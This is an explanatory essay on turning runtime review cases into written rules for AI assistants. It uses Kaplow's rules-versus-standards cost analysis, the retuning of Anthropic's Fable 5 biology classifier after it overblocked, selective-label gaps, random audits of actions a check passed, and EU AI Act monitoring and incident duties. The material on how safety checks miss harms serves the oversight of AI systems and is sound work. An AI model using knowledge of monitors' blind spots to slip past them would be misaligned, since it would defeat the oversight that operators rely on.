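9. What should happen when nobody is available to review a case? OpenAI advises developers to block the action, which suits a payment that can wait but not a car in traffic.

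## Turning runtime cases into written rules

When the print shop's owner stops a third reminder email to a dead customer's family, the shop learns something that nobody could have told the developer before deployment. If the owner only deletes the email, the next family may well get one too. Writing the decision down as a rule takes more work, but the rule applies to every later case of the same kind.

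### From one decision to a rule

The bookkeeper first collects the stopped reminder, two complaints about other badly timed letters, and any similar cases from her Friday samples. The owner then decides what should have happened in each case before anyone drafts a rule, because people tend to read old cases to suit the rule they have in mind.

The owner also has to state a reason, which is harder, because different reasons can support the same decision but lead to different rules. If the reason is that the customer was dead, the rule might be "send no reminders to customers marked as deceased". A program can apply that rule exactly, but the rule has no effect until somebody updates the customer's record. If the reason is that a regular customer had stopped replying and somebody should have telephoned, the rule might be "ask the owner before sending a third reminder to anyone who used to reply".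 This rule gives escalation a better trigger and uses facts the shop already has.

Koch suggests testing this step for what he calls policy fidelity, which is whether the control keeps the meaning of the original aim or narrows it into a "misleading heuristic". The rule about customers marked as deceased might fail, since the owner would object just as much to a reminder sent to a customer in intensive care.

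Next, the bookkeeper tests the draft rule on old cases. Suppose the shop sent 400 third reminders last year and the rule would have held 30 of them: two to the families of dead customers, five to people who were in hospital or had moved, and 23 to people who didn't want to pay. The owner can decide whether seven useful phone calls are worth 23 pointless ones. The cases that inspired the rule shouldn't count in its favour, because its author wrote it to fit them. The bookkeeper should therefore set some cases aside for the test before drafting starts.

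Finally, the developer releases the rule, perhaps running it for the first few weeks in a mode that only records which cases it would have held. The developer should keep the reason for the rule, the date and the approver's name with it. Otherwise, people may be reluctant to delete the rule years later because they won't know why it was added.

### When a rule repays the work

Lawyers face the same choice between writing a rule and leaving each case to judgement. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the content of the law is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, before people act. A court decides the content of a *standard*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, afterwards. In these terms, the print shop's daily payment limit is a rule, and "do nothing the owner would object to" is a standard.

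Kaplow argues that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. Let *F* be the cost of writing a rule, *s* the cost of deciding one case by judgement and *r* the cost of deciding it with the rule. The rule pays for itself after *n* cases, where

n = F/(s − r)

If it takes 200 hours to write and cuts each decision from 0.5 hours to 0.1, it breaks even at

200/(0.5 − 0.1) = 500 cases

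A company with ten such cases a week reaches 500 in about a year. With one every two months it would take 83 years, so rare cases are better left to judgement. The rule also has to keep working until the company reaches 500 cases. If fraudsters find a way round it within six months, all 500 must occur in that time.

Mistakes also raise the break-even point. Suppose the rule gets an extra 2% of cases wrong compared with a reviewer, and each mistake takes five hours to fix. That adds 0.1 hours to the average case and moves the break-even point up to 667.

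Some rules take little effort to write, though. The owner can write "no reminders to customers marked as deceased" in ten minutes, and the rule is worth the time from the first case. Rules also have an advantage that the formula omits. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard that gets its content only later, if they can easily find out how the rule applies to what they are about to do. An assistant can apply a rule before it sends the email, but if the owner applies a standard only after a complaint, the first family has already received the email.

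Language models weaken the case for rules in one respect, because a model can apply a loosely worded standard within seconds. If using a model cut the time per judgement from 0.5 hours to 0.15, the same rule would need 4,000 cases to break even. The owner might still prefer the rule, because people can read it and argue about it in advance.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed the law should be. A rule can be crude, like a single speed limit for every road, or it can list dozens of exceptions. Crude rules forbid some harmless things and allow some harmful ones. Adding exceptions reduces both kinds of error but makes the rule slower to write.

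### Anthropic's rewrite of its biology rules

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the model's classifier sent almost every biology request to a less capable model. Anthropic chose this crude rule so that people in other fields didn't have to wait for a more precise one, and replaced it with a more detailed rule two months later.

Anthropic's reason was that one error could do much more harm than the other. It had found in tests that Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to somebody developing a biological weapon, and it judged that the harm could be catastrophic. The line is also hard to draw, because legitimate research can look dangerous and people with bad intentions can describe their work in the same terms. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Makers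 of live vaccines also have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent.

Users found the broad setting frustrating, and its overblocking became a running joke. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests set off the classifier and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic bases the classifier's training on what it calls a constitution, a set of rules that separate allowed from restricted content. Over several weeks, staff rewrote these rules and described the harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve good or bad ends.

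Anthropic released the new version on 7 August 2026. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked and go to Claude Opus 5 instead. As a safety margin, Anthropic also still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to harmful ones. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, an access programme set up with the US government has since enrolled its first life scientists.

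#### What the 85% measures

Anthropic reported in August that the update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. In September, it described the figure as an 85% fall in how often the classifier fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different measures. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 800 on harmless elementary questions and 200 on research, cutting the 800 by 85% would leave 120. With the 200 unchanged, the total would fall to 320, a drop of 68%. A biologist whose work is all research could therefore see no improvement.

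Neither version shows how many dangerous requests the classifier misses. If 30 of the original 1,000 fallbacks came from people with dangerous aims, fallbacks could drop by 85% whether the new classifier caught all 30 or only ten. Anthropic says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is plausible after a careful rewrite, but outsiders would need miss rates from before and after the rewrite to confirm it.

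### Cases that nobody looked at

A check's misses are hard to measure because the team learns most from the cases the check flagged and little from those it passed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar difficulty with bail. The court finds out whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases that person. The known outcomes are therefore not a random sample of all defendants, and a program that learns from them lacks the same information.

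In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes a problem met while advising a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that the company's officers had approved, the repayment record showed who was right, but there was no such record for loans the officers had refused. Suppose the system would have approved 100 of the applicants the officers turned down. Depending on how many would have repaid, the officers were wrong about anywhere from 0 to 100 of them, and the system would have been wrong about the rest. Collecting more records from the same officers doesn't settle where in that range the true number lies. D'Amour suggests narrowing the range by randomly giving some officers AI advice and using the outcomes of the loans that each group approves.

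Anthropic's broad launch setting created the same kind of gap, because nobody could observe what users would have done with Fable 5's answers while Opus answered the biology requests. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) shows that if a decision-maker ignores differences between individuals, the best policy becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, because accepting cases early informs later decisions. Anthropic started strict instead. That is sensible when a single wrong acceptance could help somebody make a weapon, but the company learned less in those two months than it would have with a looser setting.

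#### Random audits

The print shop is better placed than the bail judge, because payments and emails leave records and the bookkeeper can go back and examine the ones that passed. The cost depends on how rare the missed harms are. In the invented company whose agents take a million actions a day, the check misses 17 harmful ones. If reviewers examine a random 1% of the passed actions, about 10,000 a day, and recognise every harm they see, they will find

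17 × 0.01 = 0.17

missed harms a day, or one roughly every six days. At five minutes per action, this takes about 104 full-time reviewers, more than twice the 43 who handle the flagged actions. After a month, they will have found about five. With only five, the 95% range for the true number of misses runs from about 5 to 39 a day.

The company can find more of the missed harms by sampling riskier actions more heavily. Suppose 12 of the 17 missed harms are in the tenth of passed actions that the check scored as riskiest. If reviewers take half their sample from that tenth, they will find three of those harms every five days. The other half, taken from the remaining actions, will find one harm about every 36 days. Reviewers still need that half because they can find harms that the check rates as safe only by sampling low-scoring actions, and these harms are the most likely to need a new rule.

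### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints take less work than audits and often include a reason, so the owner doesn't have to guess it. But like appeals, they are selective. Complaints about a classifier such as Fable 5's are mostly about false alarms, so a team that revised it only in response to complaints would keep loosening it, whether or not that was safe. In the print shop, the direction depends on the requirement. Suppliers' complaints about held payments push the owner towards looser checks on payments, while customers' complaints about harsh letters push the owner towards stricter checks on letters.

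The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to look actively for problems by collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and where relevant the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The purpose is to identify any need for immediate "corrective or preventive actions", according to an online copy of *Chapter IX*. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring begin to apply.

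Article 72 does not mention random samples. A provider could collect a lot of data from flagged cases and complaints and still learn nothing about the harms its checks let through unnoticed.

Providers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a limit of 15 days after the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

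After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This limits how quickly a company can turn an incident into a new rule, but the limit is justified because retraining a classifier right away may destroy the evidence of why it failed.

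The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes serious-incident reports as an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. An authority might see that failures at ten companies have the same cause when each company has seen only one failure. But this works only for harms serious enough to report. A reminder sent to a grieving family almost certainly isn't serious enough, so a developer with thousands of small shops as customers would have to collect such cases itself.

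### The next new kind of harm

A rule drawn from past cases may not cover a new kind of harm. The shop can write a good rule about bereavement and still upset a customer whose business has just burned down. The fixed rules in Yang's tests did much worse on unfamiliar cases, and the incomplete-contract argument implies that the list of rules will never be complete.

Rules can still help with new harms indirectly. If a reviewer has 20 familiar cases a week and a rule cuts each from half an hour to six minutes, she gains eight hours a week for unfamiliar ones. A well-chosen reason also applies beyond the case it came from. The rule about regular customers who suddenly stop replying might well cover a customer whose business burned down, even though it wasn't written with fires in mind.

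The owner can measure how much rules written from past cases help by checking them against later incidents. If the rules in place at the end of June would have caught 12 of the 20 incidents between July and December, writing more rules is probably worthwhile. If they would have caught only two, the owner should spend the time limiting what the assistant can do instead. The owner should keep the fallbacks in either case.

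### Habits that harden into rules

Reviewers' habits can also become rules that nobody chose. Suppose the bookkeeper tends to hold first invoices from suppliers with foreign names and approve the rest. A developer who trains a classifier on her decisions will reproduce the habit. The shop then drops most of the suppliers whose invoices are held, so it rarely finds out when one was genuine, and the records appear to support the classifier.

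Having several reviewers doesn't necessarily help. De-Arteaga (2018) proposes using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes where the experts are consistent. That works if they agree because they know something, but if they agree because they picked up the same habit from the same manager, the method builds that habit into the data.

One reply is that the habit already existed, and writing it down gives people a chance to notice it. Few owners would approve "hold first invoices from suppliers with foreign names" if they saw it written down. Training directly on past decisions skips the stage at which somebody could object, which favours Anthropic's order of work, in which people write the rules and experts comment on them before anyone trains the classifier.

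The reply doesn't address scale. One bookkeeper's habit affects one shop's suppliers, but if a developer learns from her decisions and sells the result to thousands of shops, a supplier whose payment she would have held may have trouble getting paid by any of them. The developer can reduce this risk by having a second person decide a sample of old cases without seeing the original decisions, and by calling some of the suppliers the shop turned away. Each rule can also expire after a year unless someone gives the reason for it again.
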